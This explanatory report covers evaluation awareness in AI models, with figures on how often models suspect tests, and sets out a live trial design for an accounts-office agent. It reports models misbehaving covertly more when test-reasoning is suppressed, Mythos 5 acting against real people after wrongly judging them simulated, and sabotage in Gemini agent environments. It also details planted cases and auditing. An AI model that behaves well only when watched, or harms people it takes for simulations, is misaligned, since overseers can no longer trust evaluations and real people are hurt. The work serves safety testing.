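Evaluation awareness is now common, although the figures depend heavily on what the testers count. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's own figure for the same model, which comes from examining the network's internal activity. Forkast reports results from Apollo Research, which tests models for OpenAI. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the range of rates for six OpenAI models, in a test and in real use.

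| Model and setting | What the testers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, AISI's test | Considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation | 96% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's audits | Internal signs of awareness linked to a choice it made | 43% |
| GPT-5.5 (an early version), Apollo's tests | Mentioned an alignment evaluation | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Apollo's tests | Mentioned an alignment evaluation | 16% |
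| Six OpenAI models, safety test | Mentioned a test in their reasoning | 57.0–83.7% |
| The same six models, real use | Mentioned a test in their reasoning | 4.6–23.5% |

Anthropic's figure of 43% is up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. Apollo's figure fell from 43% to 16%, but this may mean only that the newer model mentions its suspicions less often. *The Evaluation Differential* cites evidence that models recognise tests substantially more often than they mention it.

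Comparisons between models are also fragile. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models tell test transcripts from transcripts of real use. The models' rankings could change depending on which model had produced the real-use transcripts. A prompt that drew out one model's ability to spot tests could leave another performing near chance.

#### What awareness does to behaviour

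Models may behave well only when they suspect they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo that supports this concern. Covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, and decreased when they inserted reasoning about being in a test.

However, OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that agents heeded warnings less often in a safety test than in similar situations from real programming work. The gap appeared in all six models and ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

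The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain this. When the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, it succeeded 22.8% of the time, perhaps because it took the warning for a trick. In a further experiment, stating that a test was under way made no significant difference, but stating a correct or incorrect purpose substantially raised or lowered the success rate. Hsu and Arnesen matched test cases to real ones only approximately, so the sizes of the gaps are uncertain.

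Evaluation awareness can therefore cause false alarms as well as missed failures. Tests can still help compare models, because according to OpenAI the models that scored better in the test still tended to do better in real use. But if a developer reports how often a model noticed the test and doesn't measure how its behaviour changed, readers cannot correct the score in either direction. This is cheema's complaint about Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2.

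#### Fewer cues, or different ones

Tests built from real material lack many of the signs that identify a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify whole transcripts, it labelled between 98.9% and 100% of those from ordinary evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of replayed ones. Most of its classifications seemed to depend on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. In some of the real conversations it mislabelled, users were informally testing the model or asking for help with school assignments.

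But a model may treat a real setting as simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines why Mythos 5 acted against real people in AISI's internet-connected test. In the incident, and often in simulated repeats of it, the model reasoned on invalid grounds that these people were simulated parts of the test. It also frequently went ahead in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results.

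*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes two reasons a model may suspect it is being tested. The environment may be unrealistic, such as a company with no old emails. The task itself may also raise reasonable suspicion if it puts the model in a high-stakes situation where nobody would yet use it. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts, and did so more often in scenarios about resisting shutdown or acting with great autonomy.

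A live trial addresses only the first cause, and it adds its own signs that it is a test, such as low spending limits or a supervisor who approves every step. The refusals in DrivingBench suggest that a model may also react to reassurances that a trial is safe. Live trials should therefore reduce evaluation awareness a good deal when they involve ordinary work, but probably not when they involve a dramatic emergency.

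Making a test more realistic can change its result, but it can be hard to tell why. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites work on Google's Gemini agents in which measured sabotage fell to near zero after researchers made the environments more realistic and reduced the nudges to misbehave. Because both changed, either the artificial setting or the nudges may have caused the earlier sabotage.

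Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. Otherwise, testers would excuse harmful behaviour whenever a model mistook a real situation for a simulation.

### A trial for an office agent

A wholesaler, for example, might run such a trial in its accounts office. The office receives 200 requests a day from suppliers, who ask about late payments, dispute invoices and update their details. The agent is a general-purpose model that can read and send email, search the accounts and prepare payments. The wholesaler wants evidence that the agent makes a serious error in fewer than one request in 500.

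Before the trial, the testers freeze the model and its harness. To get a simulated result for comparison, they run the agent on several thousand requests from past months, using a copy of the accounts system and another model to play the suppliers. They then assign each new request to the agent or a clerk by coin flip. The agent can prepare payments of up to £1,000, and each payment is held until the next working day.

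| Measure | What counts |
|---|---|
| Serious errors | Paying the wrong supplier or amount, or sending out private data |
| Unauthorised actions | Using any account or tool outside the agreed list |
| False reports | Claiming a check or an action that the system logs do not show |
| Completed requests | Resolving the request within two working days without a clerk |
| Clerks' time | Minutes spent supervising the agent and correcting its work |
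| Delay | Time to first reply, including the slowest 1% |

Outside auditors check all of the agent's cases within a day, along with 1,000 of the clerks' cases, without knowing which are which. The testers plant errors in the files to estimate what share of errors the auditors catch.

#### Sample size

Requiring a clean record, as the 3/n limit does, would fail many good agents, so this trial allows two errors, which raises the 3 to 6.3. The number of requests needed is

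n = 6.3 × D / (p × q),

where p is the highest acceptable error rate, q is the share of errors that auditors catch, and D corrects for requests that resemble one another. If suppliers send ten requests each on average, and results for the same supplier have a correlation of 0.05, D is 1 + 9 × 0.05, or 1.45. With a p of 0.002 and a q of 0.8, the trial needs about 5,700 requests. At 100 a day, that takes between 11 and 12 weeks. If each check takes ten minutes, it also takes about three full-time auditors.

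An agent that makes one serious error in 5,000 requests would pass about 94% of the time. A rule that allowed no errors would need only about 2,700 requests, but the same agent would fail it about a third of the time.

#### Stopping rule and hidden tasks

The trial ends at the third serious error, because the agent can no longer pass. If the agent's true error rate were 2%, ten times the limit, the trial would end after about 190 requests on average, or two days' work. Any unauthorised action or false report pauses the trial until the auditors understand it. The overnight wait lets them cancel most bad payments, so the main remaining risk is an email that the wholesaler cannot take back.

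Ordinary requests may include few difficult cases, so cooperating suppliers also send 60 planted ones. For example, a supplier might ask for payment to a new bank account without the usual confirmation. The developer does not see the planted cases in advance, so it cannot prepare the system for them. The testers report these results separately so they do not distort the error rate for ordinary work.

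The testers can check whether the planted requests look like tests by asking another model to pick them out from real ones. They can also tell the agent in half of the planted cases that it is being evaluated, and compare the two halves. With 30 cases in each half, they could detect only a large effect, such as a fall in the success rate from 90% to about 60%. Hsu and Arnesen found a larger difference than that between correct and incorrect guesses about a test's purpose.

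After the trial, the testers replay each live failure at least ten times in the copy of the office to classify it as unscored, unsampled or unmodelled. An unmodelled failure might involve a supplier who changes their story halfway through, if the simulated suppliers were unable to do that.

#### What the trial could not show

Passing the trial would provide little evidence about rare disasters, because a failure that occurs once in 50,000 requests has about an 11% chance of appearing in 5,700 requests. The result would not apply to a hospital's accounts office, to the same agent handling payroll, or to the next version of the model. It also would not show what happens when most suppliers use agents too, or whether clerks who handed their work to an agent several years ago can still spot a mistake.

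The payment limit also leaves larger payments untested. An agent that handles £1,000 payments correctly may behave differently with £1 million, either because the task is different or because the agent inferred from the low limit that it was being tested. The wholesaler could raise the limit in stages and keep the auditors in place at each stage, but large payments are rarer, so collecting the same amount of evidence about them would take much longer.
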